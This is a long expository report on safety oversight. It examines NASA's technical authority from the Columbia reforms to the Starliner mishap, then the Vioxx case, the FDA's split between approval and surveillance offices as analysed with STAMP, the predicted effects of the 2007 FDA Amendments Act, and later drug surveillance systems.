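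In emails to NASA's executives in 2006, Griffin described a system of three separate certifications before a flight. The technical authority certified that the requirements would keep the flight safe, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety organisation certified that the programme manager had complied. Each answered to the administrator through a different chain of command, and the technical authority's ran through the directors of the field centres. He let centre directors argue against a programme's decisions about performance, but gave programme managers and their superiors the final say unless the administrator's office overruled them.

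The reform spread authority through the engineering organisations, which made a bottleneck at a few warrant holders less likely, as the group had recommended. But it may have worsened another of the group's concerns by giving authority to engineers who worked on the projects they were supposed to check, a conflict that the trusted agents had already faced but the warrant holders had not.

NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, raised a similar concern in *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005). It said the original plan had already posed "some risks to independence", and that the new version might not be what the Columbia board had envisioned if it relied on centre directors to guarantee independence. It warned that centre directors would have to keep strictly to their duties to the institution and avoid the informal chains of command that had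 preceded the accident. NASA had also decided not to pay the shuttle's safety staff directly from headquarters, although the board had recommended it, and agreed instead to expand audits by the headquarters safety office.

### How technical authority works now

NASA has kept the basic arrangement. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* list three kinds of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. The administrator delegates authority through the heads of the headquarters offices to the centre directors, who delegate it to their staff. These staff sit on the boards that control project changes and must approve any change to, or waiver of, requirements their organisations own. NASA's magazine for project managers summed up the principle as "projects don't check their own work". NASA's training material uses the refusal to photograph Columbia in orbit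 as an example of the pressure that people with technical authority should resist.

This gives NASA one of the board's main reforms, because a programme can no longer waive those requirements by itself. But a centre director still has to help a programme succeed while overseeing the engineers who may have to stop it. *NASA Chief Overhauls Space Agency* quotes a memo in which Charles Bolden, Griffin's successor as administrator, said that centre directors held no programme budgets but were responsible for helping programmes resolve their technical and programmatic risks. Close contact with the programme gives the engineers better information but makes it harder for them to refuse.

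The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, has become increasingly concerned about the wider system. Its *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) focused on leadership, risk management and safety culture. A year later the panel named technical authority, staffing, budgets, purchasing and the growing complexity of human spaceflight among the connected problems behind NASA's biggest challenges. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel said technical authority must be independent of cost and schedule pressure, apply standards consistently across programmes, have adequate resources and have lasting support from NASA's leaders. The panel's chair, Susan Helms, had been one of the seven task group members who criticised the return to flight in 2005.

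SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960. The panel warned that the loss of staff, combined with contracts under which NASA buys a service from a company, was depriving NASA of the technical oversight it needed for its Moon missions. It also praised the agency for improving its risk management in 2025 despite the upheaval.

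### Starliner

The 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, its first with astronauts, showed how these pressures can affect a mission. As the capsule approached the International Space Station on 6 June, five of its 28 thrusters failed, according to Payload's *NASA agency failed Starliner astronauts*, and the crew docked after four of the thrusters had recovered. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025, nine months after launching for a planned stay of one or two weeks.

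NASA did not declare the Starliner incident a mishap at the time. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought this left it unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* explains that a declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. As with the foam strikes before Columbia, how NASA classified the event determined who examined it. NASA's rules require a mishap declaration after an injury, destroyed property or a failed mission, but leave senior leaders to judge whether a less clear-cut event is a "high visibility close call".

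In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the Starliner flight. A year later it published the team's report and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) reprints the announcement, in which the administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that NASA had let its aim of having two companies that could carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. The Space Review quotes his remark that witnesses routinely believed managers in the commercial crew programme could succeed only if Starliner launched. Roberto (2026), a management scholar who had studied the Columbia accident, pointed to a passage on how leaders at NASA and Boeing had conveyed a willingness to accept risk, which divided their joint team.

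The investigators also criticised how NASA bought the spacecraft. In a passage quoted in *NASA on Starliner too much freedom caused the failure*, a post on the opinion blog Behind the Black, they found that NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the contract had left it with too little knowledge of the system to accept it properly. NASA had relied on the company to lead development and kept its own oversight to a minimum. This resembles the contracting scenario in the group's shuttle model, in which risk climbed once NASA could no longer check its contractors' work. The comparison is this report's own, and one flight cannot show where a tipping point lies.

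NASA's announcement does not mention technical authority, so it does not show whether the engineers who held it objected or whether anyone overruled them. But the pressures it describes, which technical authority exists to resist, still affected engineering decisions. The decision to bring the capsule home without its crew shows that the pressures did not determine every outcome.

### Predictions nobody tested

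No published study appears to have tested the group's predictions against what happened at NASA. Dulac and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that the proposed indicators still needed to be evaluated on the real system. One of Leveson's students then built a prototype screen on which managers could run the model and follow the indicators, but by 2007 the group had noted that NASA's reorganisation had left the model out of date. The organisation the model described did not last long enough to show whether it would succeed or collapse.

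The shuttle's safety record cannot settle the matter either. After Columbia, it flew 22 more times without losing a crew before retiring in 2011, but that is too few flights to distinguish a low risk from one several times higher.

A proper test would compare NASA's yearly figures for open investigations, waivers (including those recorded under other names), and the recruitment and turnover of its technical authorities with later incidents. The recent staff losses make the recruitment figures especially interesting, although an agency-wide cut may show little about whether NASA's best engineers still want these jobs. Cost and schedule figures can't replace these measures. In July 2026 congressional auditors reported, in GAO's *NASA* (2026), that most of the agency's major projects in development had seen no delay or cost overrun in the past year, but in the group's simulations managers could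 have seen equally reassuring figures while risk was rising.

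## Vioxx and the American drug safety system, 1999 to 2010

NASA's safety offices could advise the shuttle programme but could rarely stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, had a similar weakness. One of its offices approved new drugs and another monitored them for harm once they were on sale, but only the approving office could order a drug off the market. Matthieu Couturier, one of Leveson's students at MIT, used STAMP to study this system through the case of the painkiller Vioxx. Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

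### From approval to withdrawal

Seven weeks after the withdrawal, the US Senate Finance Committee held a hearing, published as *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). The Stanford physician Gurkipal Singh testified that older anti-inflammatory painkillers can make the stomach bleed, which he and his colleagues had estimated led to more than 103,000 hospital admissions and 16,500 deaths a year. Vioxx belonged to a new class of drugs, the COX-2 inhibitors, which were meant to relieve pain equally well with less bleeding. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, told PBS that the agency had not let Merck claim better stomach safety at that point.

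When the FDA approved Vioxx, there was little evidence about its effect on the heart. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, testified that by then only 371 patients had taken 12.5 milligrams of the drug for a year or more, and 381 had taken 25 milligrams. If 1.5 in every 1,000 such patients would have a heart attack in a normal year, a group of 380 would average about 0.6 heart attacks, or 1.1 if the drug doubled the risk, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. An FDA reviewer noticed that heart attacks, strokes and similar events were about three times as common on Vioxx as on placebo in six-week trials, and wrote that settling the question would take a larger database.

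In January 1999 Merck had started a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. It gave about 8,000 adults with rheumatoid arthritis a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. By March 2000 Merck knew that the Vioxx patients had fewer stomach and gut problems but five times as many heart attacks. Psaty calculated that treating 1,000 such patients with Vioxx for a year would prevent 24 stomach and gut events, about eight of them serious, and add six heart attacks.

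Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx was harmless. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not test this directly. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, and according to Singh, FDA reviewers concluded that it could not have done so.

The FDA received the results in June 2000 and put them to an advisory committee in February 2001, but the label did not change until April 2002. Even then, the heart risk appeared under "precautions" instead of the more prominent "warnings". Meanwhile, Leveson notes, Merck was spending more than $100 million a year advertising Vioxx to the public. In September 2001, the FDA told the company to stop misleading doctors about the drug's effects on the heart. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, testified that the new label had no effect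 on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Graham had begun his own study with Kaiser Permanente, a health provider whose records covered 1.4 million members. The study took nearly three years and compared people on Vioxx with people on its main rival, Celebrex. Psaty told the senators that the study linked Vioxx to a 50 per cent higher risk of heart attack at doses up to 25 milligrams, and a 375 per cent higher risk above that.

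Merck's APPROVe trial, which began in 2001, compared 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day with a placebo, in an effort to show that the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attack or stroke, and the difference emerged after about 18 months. Topol's *Failing the Public Health* puts the excess at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. This ended the argument, because naproxen could not explain a difference between Vioxx and a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, when about two million people were taking it.

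### How many people it harmed

Couturier (2010) writes in the abstract of *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP* that the drug "killed an estimated 27,000 people in the United States". Leveson's book gives the figure as "more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths". Both figures appear to come from Graham's Kaiser study, which counted cases, including people who survived. Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Berman (2021) cites a press report that gives the exact number as 27,785. If 30 to 40 per cent of these people died, the share Graham assumed for a larger estimate, the study implies about 8,000 to 11,000 deaths, roughly a third of the number in Couturier's abstract.

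Graham's larger estimate instead used the risks found in VIGOR and APPROVe. Applying them to everyone who had taken Vioxx over five years gave 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases, or about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet* gives the top of this range as "as many as 55,000". Topol, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, estimated 160,000 cases. A toll of 27,000 deaths is therefore possible, but it is near the low end of an estimate that Couturier apparently did not use.

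These methods could err in either direction. The trials followed people who took Vioxx every day, often for many months, while many ordinary patients must have taken it for only a few weeks, so the risks measured in the trials may be too high for them. But VIGOR also excluded patients with recent heart disease, who were at higher risk. The Kaiser figure depends on Celebrex being safe for the heart, and would be too low if Celebrex also caused heart attacks. Graham called that figure "extremely conservative". The true number is unknown, but every estimate is in the tens of thousands of cases.

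### The drug safety system as a control structure

Couturier's thesis formed the basis of a paper by Leveson, Couturier and colleagues, in *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*, which came out in 2012. It gives the system the goal of providing safe and effective drugs that improve Americans' long-term health. Two kinds of loss can defeat that goal: a treatment harms patients, or patients do not get the treatment they need. The group identified three hazards that could lead to these losses:

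- The public is exposed to an unsafe drug, for instance because the label is wrong, or because nobody acts when evidence of harm appears.
- People take drugs unsafely, in the wrong dose or combination, or for the wrong condition.
- Patients do not get an effective treatment they need, because no company develops it, the FDA delays or refuses it, they cannot afford it, or their doctor does not prescribe it.

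The control structure runs from Congress, which sets the FDA's budget and passes the laws that govern it, through the health department and the FDA's commissioner to the agency's drug centre. The FDA controls the companies by approving drugs, setting labels and sending warning letters. Insurers control access by choosing which drugs to pay for, and doctors control it by writing prescriptions. Patients provide feedback by telling doctors about side effects, and researchers, journals and companies also provide information. The diagram also includes shareholders, trade associations and patient groups, which put pressure on the others. It leaves out pharmacies, which had no important role in the Vioxx decisions.

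### A choice between two risks

If a sensor fails or the evidence is unclear, engineers who control a missile can safely choose not to launch it. A drug regulator has no such safe default, because a patient who goes without a painkiller stays in pain, and one who takes an older painkiller may develop stomach bleeding. Leveson and colleagues call the missile decision a risk/no-risk problem and the drug decision a risk/risk problem.

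All four types of unsafe control action therefore apply in both directions. Approving a dangerous drug is unsafe, and so is refusing or withdrawing a useful one. The regulator also needs to know how large each risk is among the people who will use the drug. In the case of VIGOR, Psaty pointed out that preventing eight serious stomach and gut events does not clearly outweigh causing six heart attacks, because about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, while most people recover fully from stomach and gut events. Many users were also sicker than the trial's patients. In one later study, 42 per cent of people on Vioxx had a history of major heart or circulatory disease, and the naproxen users had heart attacks at about eight times the rate of patients who would have qualified for VIGOR.

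VIGOR's figures imply about 1.5 heart attacks a year per 1,000 patients on naproxen. Among patients with eight times that risk, Vioxx would add 12 heart attacks a year per 1,000 even if it only doubled the rate, which is more than the number of serious stomach and gut events it prevented per 1,000 patients in the trial. For someone with a healthy heart and a history of bleeding ulcers, the benefits of Vioxx could outweigh its risks.

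The regulator must also decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The FDA testified that it approves a drug only if the demonstrated benefit outweighs the known risk. That comparison leaves out any risk that nobody has studied. Graham complained that after approval the agency treated a drug as safe until a study showed harm with 95 per cent certainty, and compared this to calling a gun unloaded because it has bullets in only 90 of its 100 chambers. The analogy is loose, because the statistical threshold limits how often researchers will find harm in a harmless drug and does not give the probability that a particular drug is harmful. His stronger point is that meeting the threshold can take a very large study, which often nobody carries out.

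Senator Don Nickles argued the opposite at the hearing, warning that if Congress was too hard on the FDA, the agency would grow cautious, approvals would take longer, and people would die waiting. This argument has less force for Vioxx than for a new cancer drug because, according to Singh, nearly 30 similar painkillers were already on sale in the United States, including Celebrex.

### The office that approved and the office that watched

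The method examines each controller's responsibilities, the context in which it worked, its process model and its unsafe control actions. Leveson and colleagues ask why a decision made sense to whoever made it, and do not assign blame. Their account overlaps with the Senate testimony partly because Psaty, who testified, later co-wrote the paper.

The FDA's Office of New Drugs had to judge without needless delay whether drugs were safe and effective, set and update their labels, require further safety tests where long-term harm was possible, and remove drugs whose risks outweighed their benefits. It therefore reviewed its own earlier decisions, and a recall could damage its reputation. Fees from drug companies paid for part of its work. It also had to negotiate label changes with the manufacturer, and these negotiations could stall.

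Its staff seem to have believed that the evidence was unclear and that the 2002 label had dealt with the problem. Scientific American's *Avoiding Another Vioxx* quotes Sandra Kweder, the office's deputy director, as saying that conflicting studies had "stumped" the agency and its advisers. Graham testified that the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis in August 2004, and that no manager at a senior meeting on 22 September thought the drug had an outstanding safety problem. Merck withdrew the drug eight days later.

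The office's main unsafe control actions were changing the label late and weakly and never obtaining a trial designed to measure heart attacks. Topol wrote that the FDA had the authority to order such a trial, but that authority was probably less clear than he implied, because Congress only gave the agency explicit power in 2007 to require safety studies of drugs already on sale.

The surveillance office, then called the Office of Drug Safety and now the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, analysed reports of side effects. It could recommend withdrawing a drug but had no power to act on its recommendations, and the feedback it received was poor. Doctors' reports can reveal a rare and unusual injury, but heart attacks are common, and a doctor whose elderly patient has one will seldom suspect a painkiller. The FDA's scientists could not rely on these reports for Vioxx, so they turned to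 Kaiser's records.

Graham believed the high dose was dangerous, but his office's managers did not accept his findings. He testified that they pressed him to soften his conclusions and that one called the study a "scientific rumor". The head of the Office of New Drugs suggested he change his conclusions because the FDA was not planning a warning against the high dose. On this account, the office that controlled the decision was also trying to control the evidence for it. The FDA's acting commissioner disputed Graham's account and said he had not followed agency procedures. The agency had funded his study and paid for him to present it in France.

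Official inquiries found a wider problem. *The Future of Drug Safety*, an Institute of Medicine report that the National Academies published in 2007, described signs of "an organizational culture in crisis" in the drug centre. Drug Discovery and Development reported that congressional auditors later found that the FDA still gave most decision-making power to the scientists who approved drugs. The split between approval and safety staff was known before the STAMP analysis, since Singh and Psaty had both asked for an independent drug safety office in 2004. The STAMP analysis placed the split within a larger system, in which an independent office would still depend on evidence from Merck, journals and doctors.

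### Merck, the journals and the doctors

Merck was responsible for testing Vioxx, labelling it correctly, telling the FDA and doctors promptly about new risks, and withdrawing it if it was unsafe. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, 11 per cent of the company's revenue.

Merck's process model is the hardest to describe. The company publicly maintained that naproxen explained the VIGOR results. But Psaty testified that in 1996 its scientists had expected more heart disease in patients taking Vioxx than in those taking an aspirin-like drug. He also testified that by April 1998 they knew Vioxx disabled one of the blood vessels' main defences against clotting. According to Singh, they discussed trial designs in 1997 that would leave out people with weak hearts, and one worried that keeping patients off aspirin would cause heart attacks that would "kill the drug".

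Leveson lists the unsafe control actions that critics have accused Merck of:

- reporting trial results inaccurately to the FDA
- running at least one trial without a proper safety board
- marketing the drug misleadingly
- having its own staff write journal articles for outside researchers to sign
- paying a publisher to create fake medical journals.

By contrast, a review that Merck commissioned concluded that senior executives had not mishandled the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck's Vioxx Conduct Receives Passing Grade In Review By Outside Firm*.

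This dispute is hard to analyze with a method that looks for the mistaken belief behind each unsafe act. If Merck's staff believed the naproxen theory, the company had a wrong process model. If they doubted it, their own model was fairly accurate, and the harm came from giving the FDA and doctors a wrong one. Better information would help a mistaken company, but if a company is misleading its regulator, someone else needs to hold the data.

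Medical journals are supposed to give doctors accurate and balanced evidence, but editors depend heavily on what authors send them. The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s November 2000 report of the VIGOR trial included 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. Merck later said that the other three had happened after the trial's cut-off date, and it had told the FDA about them that October. The Chemistry World article *The name Vioxx has become synonymous with disaster in the pharmaceutical industry* reports that the full data, including all 20 heart attacks, appeared on the FDA's website, where few doctors were likely to look. Berman argues that conflicts of interest affected both the journal and the FDA.

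Another Merck trial, ADVANTAGE, again found that Vioxx was gentler on the gut than naproxen but no better at relieving pain. The paper's first author had no part in the study until Merck gave him a finished manuscript. Company documents suggest that the marketing department had started the trial to get doctors used to prescribing Vioxx.

Doctors had to weigh each patient's risks, keep up with the evidence, watch for side effects and report them. They were short of time, they got much of what they knew from sales representatives, and their patients asked for drugs they had seen advertised. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, specialists saw the new class of drugs as a possible major advance, and doctors were unaware of its risks to the heart. With that process model, a doctor could reasonably prescribe Vioxx to an older patient with arthritis and heart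 disease, even though it was unsafe.

The committee that chose drugs for Group Health Cooperative, a health plan where Psaty did research, responded differently to the same published evidence and decided after VIGOR not to add Vioxx to its list. It could compare the trial's benefits and harms and decide for thousands of patients at once. This is only one case, but it suggests that a controller with time to study the evidence available in 2000 had enough to act on.

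### The gap analysis

Couturier traced each safety goal to the controllers responsible for it and found that every goal had at least one. Leveson writes that the structure "looks strong and potentially effective" on paper. But some goals were assigned to several controllers.

The FDA, manufacturers and doctors all had to monitor drugs for harm. The danger, as at Walkerton, was that each would rely on the others. With Vioxx, doctors relied on the FDA's approval and label, the FDA relied mainly on Merck's trials, and Merck ran no trial to measure heart risk. In April 2000 the FDA recommended an animal study of the drug's effects on the heart, but nobody did it.

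Leveson and colleagues also concluded that a safety rule gives drug companies a reason to avoid studies that might show their drugs are dangerous. Companies must by law report all information about side effects to the FDA, so a company that finds harm in a study has to disclose it, and may then lose sales or face lawsuits.

Vioxx supports this only in part. Merck never ran a trial designed to test the drug's effect on the heart, but it did run VIGOR and APPROVe, the studies that exposed the risk. It ran them to win new claims and new customers for the drug, and found the heart attacks incidentally. Commercial trials can therefore reveal harm that a company does not want to find, but only when the company has a marketing reason to run them, and only in the patients it chooses to include.

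A duty to report test results would have helped at Walkerton because the laboratory was already testing the water. But a drug company decides for itself whether to run many of its tests, so a duty to report does little unless someone else can require the tests.

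## What the models predicted for the 2007 drug safety law

In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA new safety powers in the FDA Amendments Act. Couturier, and later Leveson and colleagues, added the law's changes to system dynamics models of the drug safety system and traced what else each change would affect.

The group first modelled the pressures on each body separately, then combined these models into two larger ones. One covers doctors' decisions to prescribe a drug, and the other the decision to recall it. Patients need a prescription to get the drug, and doctors cannot prescribe it once it has left the market.

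### The prescribing model

In the model's reinforcing loop, the company earns more as doctors write more prescriptions, and it spends part of the money on sales representatives and advertising, which lead doctors to prescribe even more. In the balancing loop, as more people take the drug, it harms more of them, and doctors who learn of the harm prescribe it less.

The two loops settle at the level of prescribing where marketing and bad news balance, and a larger advertising budget raises that level. In theory, according to Leveson and colleagues, doctors at that level prescribe the drug only when its benefits outweigh its risks, but nothing in the loops guarantees this.

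A more detailed version of the model includes the steps by which doctors learn about a side effect. Someone has to notice the injury, suspect the drug and report it. The data must be good enough to show a clear link, and journals must publish the unfavourable studies. With Vioxx, almost every step went wrong. Patients' requests, insurers' coverage and the years left on the patent strengthen the marketing side of the model.

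Delay weakens the balancing loop, as in the Ontario and NASA models. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors write 100,000 prescriptions for a new drug in its first month, and that marketing raises the number by 5 per cent a month. They will have written about 680,000 prescriptions if a warning reaches them after six months, and about 4.45 million if it takes two years. A delay four times as long exposes patients to about six and a half times as many prescriptions. After two years, monthly sales will also have roughly tripled, which gives the company more money to respond to the warning.

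Doctors had written millions of prescriptions for Vioxx before anyone acknowledged its first severe side effects. The data then took more time to reach the journals.

### The recall model

Either the company or the FDA can start a recall. A company that has spent heavily on a drug expects large earnings from it, so it tries to keep the drug on sale and win approval for new uses. If it succeeds, expected earnings rise, and so does the pressure to keep selling. This pressure is greatest when the patent has years to run or when the drug brings in much of the company's revenue. Reports of harm, unfavourable studies and the risk of lawsuits create pressure to withdraw the drug.

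The company also presses the FDA to soften warnings, resist label changes and avoid a recall. The agency's Office of New Drugs has its reputation and fee income to protect. Patient groups and doctors who like the drug add to the pressure. The surveillance office and the evidence of harm push toward a recall, but the group writes that they "have a lot of inertia to overcome".

In the model, the availability of a replacement should also make a recall easier. Vioxx had many close substitutes, yet it stayed on sale for more than five years. If the model is right, the other pressures must have been strong.

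### User fees as a feedback loop

Drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, and in return the agency commits to targets, mostly for speed. Review times fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010). Fees rose from 9.7 per cent of the human drug programme's budget in 1994 to 44.7 per cent in 2007. According to Leveson, they allowed the FDA to increase its review staff by 77 per cent between 1993 and 2002.

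In the group's model of the FDA, these fees unbalance the agency. Faster reviews leave less time to collect data before approval, and each new drug adds to the number that the surveillance office must watch. The model assumes that fees could pay only for approvals. That was no longer quite true in Vioxx's last years on the market, because from October 2002 the FDA could also spend fees on monitoring newly approved drugs for up to three years, though Vioxx was too old to qualify.

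Leveson and colleagues argue that the Office of New Drugs must keep enough profitable drugs on the market to preserve its funding. This pressure is probably weaker for any single drug than they suggest, because Congress sets the total fee revenue for each year, and drug applications, factories and products on sale must each provide a third of it. Losing one product would mostly shift its share of the fees to the others.

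The dependence is clearer when the fees come up for renewal. The FDA's authority to collect them expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its next set of targets with the industry before Congress votes. In 2007 the authority was due to lapse on 1 October, and the Amendments Act became law on 27 September. The act renewed the fees and also gave the FDA its new safety powers. The Congressional Research Service describes renewing the fees as the main reason for the legislation.

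### What Congress changed

The official purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) included strengthening the FDA's powers over drugs already on the market. The changes most relevant to the models were these:

- The FDA could order a new warning on a label without the manufacturer's agreement.
- It could require companies to carry out safety studies after approval.
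- It could require a programme to manage a drug's risks, known as a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy.
- It had to develop active surveillance, which means searching health records for signs of harm instead of waiting for doctors to report them.
- Companies had to register most trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. For approved products, they generally had to submit basic results within a year of the trial's end.
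- Companies could pay the FDA to review television advertisements before broadcast, but the reviews were voluntary and the agency's response was only advice.
- The FDA had to reduce, step by step, the number of advisers it allowed to serve despite a financial conflict of interest.

Congress set the basic fees at about $393 million a year and added $225 million over five years for drug safety, an average of $45 million a year, or roughly a tenth of the total. According to Leveson and colleagues, the safety money included $25 million a year to develop active surveillance. Congress also removed the three-year limit, so the FDA could spend fees on monitoring older drugs.

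The trial registry would not have immediately solved the problem of the VIGOR heart attacks, because its basic results covered a trial's main outcomes and its patients, while Congress left the rules for reporting side effects to a later regulation.

### Seven predictions that someone could check

Leveson and colleagues expected most of the law to work as Congress intended, and said this was "not very surprising". They were more interested in the parts that might fail. They didn't propose tests for their predictions, but each one implies something that should show up in the FDA's records:

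1. Better data will bring warnings sooner. Linked health records should reveal harm earlier than doctors' reports do, though never before the drug has hurt its first patients. The time between the first sign of harm and the FDA's response should fall.
2. The powers over labels and studies will help the FDA to act faster. Vioxx's label changed 22 months after the agency received the VIGOR results, so later label changes should take much less time.
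3. Tighter control of advertising and more open trial results will weaken the influence of marketing on doctors. Prescriptions should fall after a serious warning, which did not happen with high-dose Vioxx.
4. Fees for safety work may make the surveillance office depend on the industry too. This is the hardest prediction to test, because a fall in recalls might mean either that the office had become timid or that drugs had become safer.
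5. The new duties may outrun the staff. The FDA would have to analyse more reports of harm, watch more advertisements and approve risk programmes, so a shortage of people should produce backlogs and missed deadlines.
6. The surveillance office will remain an adviser. When it disagrees with the Office of New Drugs about a label or a recall, the Office of New Drugs should usually prevail.
7. Tighter conflict rules may make good advisers harder to find, because many leading specialists have ties to drug companies. Congress required the FDA to report each year on vacancies and on how many nominees were willing to serve, which makes this prediction unusually easy to check.

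Not all of these predictions are forecasts in the strict sense. Couturier finished his thesis three years after the law passed, and by 2012 the group could already cite hospitals' and pharmacies' worries about the new risk programmes. The prediction about the surveillance office mostly describes what Congress had left unchanged.

The group warned that the extra duties could reduce safety overall if they forced the FDA to spread its staff too thinly. The group's model of NASA's technical authority showed a similar overload, but for the FDA it had no figures to estimate where a tipping point might lie.

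### What Congress took from the Institute of Medicine

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to examine the drug safety system. Its report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), made 25 recommendations that shaped much of the law. Leveson and colleagues found that Congress had adopted most of them but left out several that mattered in their models.

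| Institute of Medicine's recommendation | The 2007 law |
|---|---|
| Power to impose label changes, further studies and limits on distribution | New powers over labels, studies and risk programmes |
| Compulsory registration of trials, with a summary of results | Compulsory registration, with results for approved products |
| A substantial majority of advisers free of significant financial ties | Gradual cut in the number of conflict waivers |
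| General tax revenue for the new safety work | Mostly industry fees |
| Joint authority for the surveillance office over safety actions after approval | No change in who decides |
| A fixed six-year term for the FDA's commissioner | No fixed term |

The Institute of Medicine preferred funding from general tax revenue, but said that if Congress would not provide enough, it should greatly loosen the restrictions on how the FDA could spend fees. The 2007 law came close to this second choice by loosening the restrictions. Leveson and colleagues thought this would still strengthen the pressure against recalls, and they wanted taxpayers to fund the surveillance office.

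The institute recommended that that office share authority with the Office of New Drugs and place one of its staff on each review team, while Leveson and colleagues favoured a completely independent office that could overrule the people who had approved a drug. Shared authority keeps the safety staff close to the data, but someone still has to settle stubborn disagreements between the two offices. An independent office avoids this problem, but its staff may know less about each drug. NASA faced much the same trade-off when it moved technical authority into its engineering organisations. In its reply to the institute, *The Future of Drug Safety*, FDA promised organisational changes to improve communication between review and safety staff, but these would not by themselves give the safety staff more power.

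The institute proposed the six-year term to address the high turnover of commissioners. The president could have removed a commissioner early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Leveson and colleagues agreed that without stable leadership, the FDA would face little pressure to keep its long-term safety promises.

They also criticized Congress and the institute more broadly for concentrating on the FDA and neglecting doctors, journals and the companies' influence over both. This is a fair criticism of the institute's recommendations, most of which are addressed to Congress, the health department or the FDA. However, the institute did discuss the duties of doctors, researchers and patients, and it proposed a partnership with insurers, hospitals and drug companies to pay for important safety studies.

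The modellers based their own additional recommendations on the prescribing model. They wanted more trials comparing drugs with one another, sources of information for doctors that did not depend on drug companies, and public disclosure of company payments to the doctors who study their drugs. Massachusetts already had a database of payments to its doctors, and many hospitals there had restricted visits from sales representatives. Leveson and colleagues also noted that neither the law nor the institute's report defined how much certainty a recall requires, but they did not suggest a standard.

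### What an untested model can predict

The group showed its models to individual experts and held two review sessions with people from drug companies and their trade association, health care, the FDA and universities. It tested the parts for which it had data or could at least judge whether the results were reasonable. It could not validate the models as a whole because companies kept much of the data confidential, the Vioxx lawsuits prevented the release of more, and some data did not exist.

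Leveson and colleagues therefore used the drug models qualitatively, tracing arrows from one factor to the next instead of running simulations as they had for NASA. The experts' review makes it more likely that the arrows point the right way, but it does not show how strong each effect is.

This matters most for user fees, which have two opposing effects. Suppose the surveillance office finds eight dangerous drugs and the FDA acts on 80 per cent of them, or 6.4 on average. Extra fees pay for more staff, who find ten. If pressure from the industry cuts the share to 60 per cent, the FDA acts on only six, and the public is worse off. If the share falls only to 70 per cent, it acts on seven, and the fees have helped. The group's diagram is consistent with both results, so Leveson and colleagues could say only that the new pressure might "offset and negate" the benefit.

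## How the drug surveillance reforms have worked, 2008 to 2026

The 2007 law added feedback to the FDA's control loop through record searches and required studies, and control actions through label orders and risk programmes. Voluntary reporting, which the agency had relied on when Vioxx was on sale, continued.

### Reports from doctors and patients

The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) collects reports of harm to people who were taking a drug. Doctors and patients send them voluntarily, while manufacturers must pass on the cases they learn about. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026) counted 32.8 million reports in the system in March 2026. The yearly number rose from 1.2 million in 2014 to nearly 2.4 million in 2022, and was still above two million in 2025.

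Many reports lack basic details, and more than a third omit the patient's age. The FDA also has no reliable count of how many people took each drug, so it cannot calculate a rate from the reports. The arthritis drug Humira had the most reports, with 662,612, but that may only be because many people have taken it for a long time.

These reports still lead to many of the FDA's safety actions. Researchers at Yale examined 603 potential safety signals, or signs that a drug might be causing harm, that the FDA drew from FAERS between 2008 and 2019. Physician's Weekly reports that the agency had resolved 68.5 per cent of them by December 2021 and acted on 78 per cent of those, nearly always by changing the label.

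The evidence behind these actions was often thin. According to FDAnews' *Most Safety-Inspired Labeling Changes Aren't Supported by Published Studies, Study Finds*, published studies supported fewer than a third of the actions for signals from 2014 and 2015. The FDA's record-searching system, which was still new in those years, had corroborated none.

### How a Sentinel search works

The FDA built the record-searching system, called Sentinel, to meet the 2007 law's demand for active surveillance. It relies mainly on insurance claims, which record patients' diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how it works:

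1. Insurers and other data partners convert their records into a common format and keep them on their own sites.
2. The FDA chooses a question, such as whether people on one drug have more heart attacks than similar people on another.
3. The operations centre sends the same computer program to the partners.
4. Each partner runs the program on its own records and returns summary results.
5. The centre combines the results into a report for the FDA.

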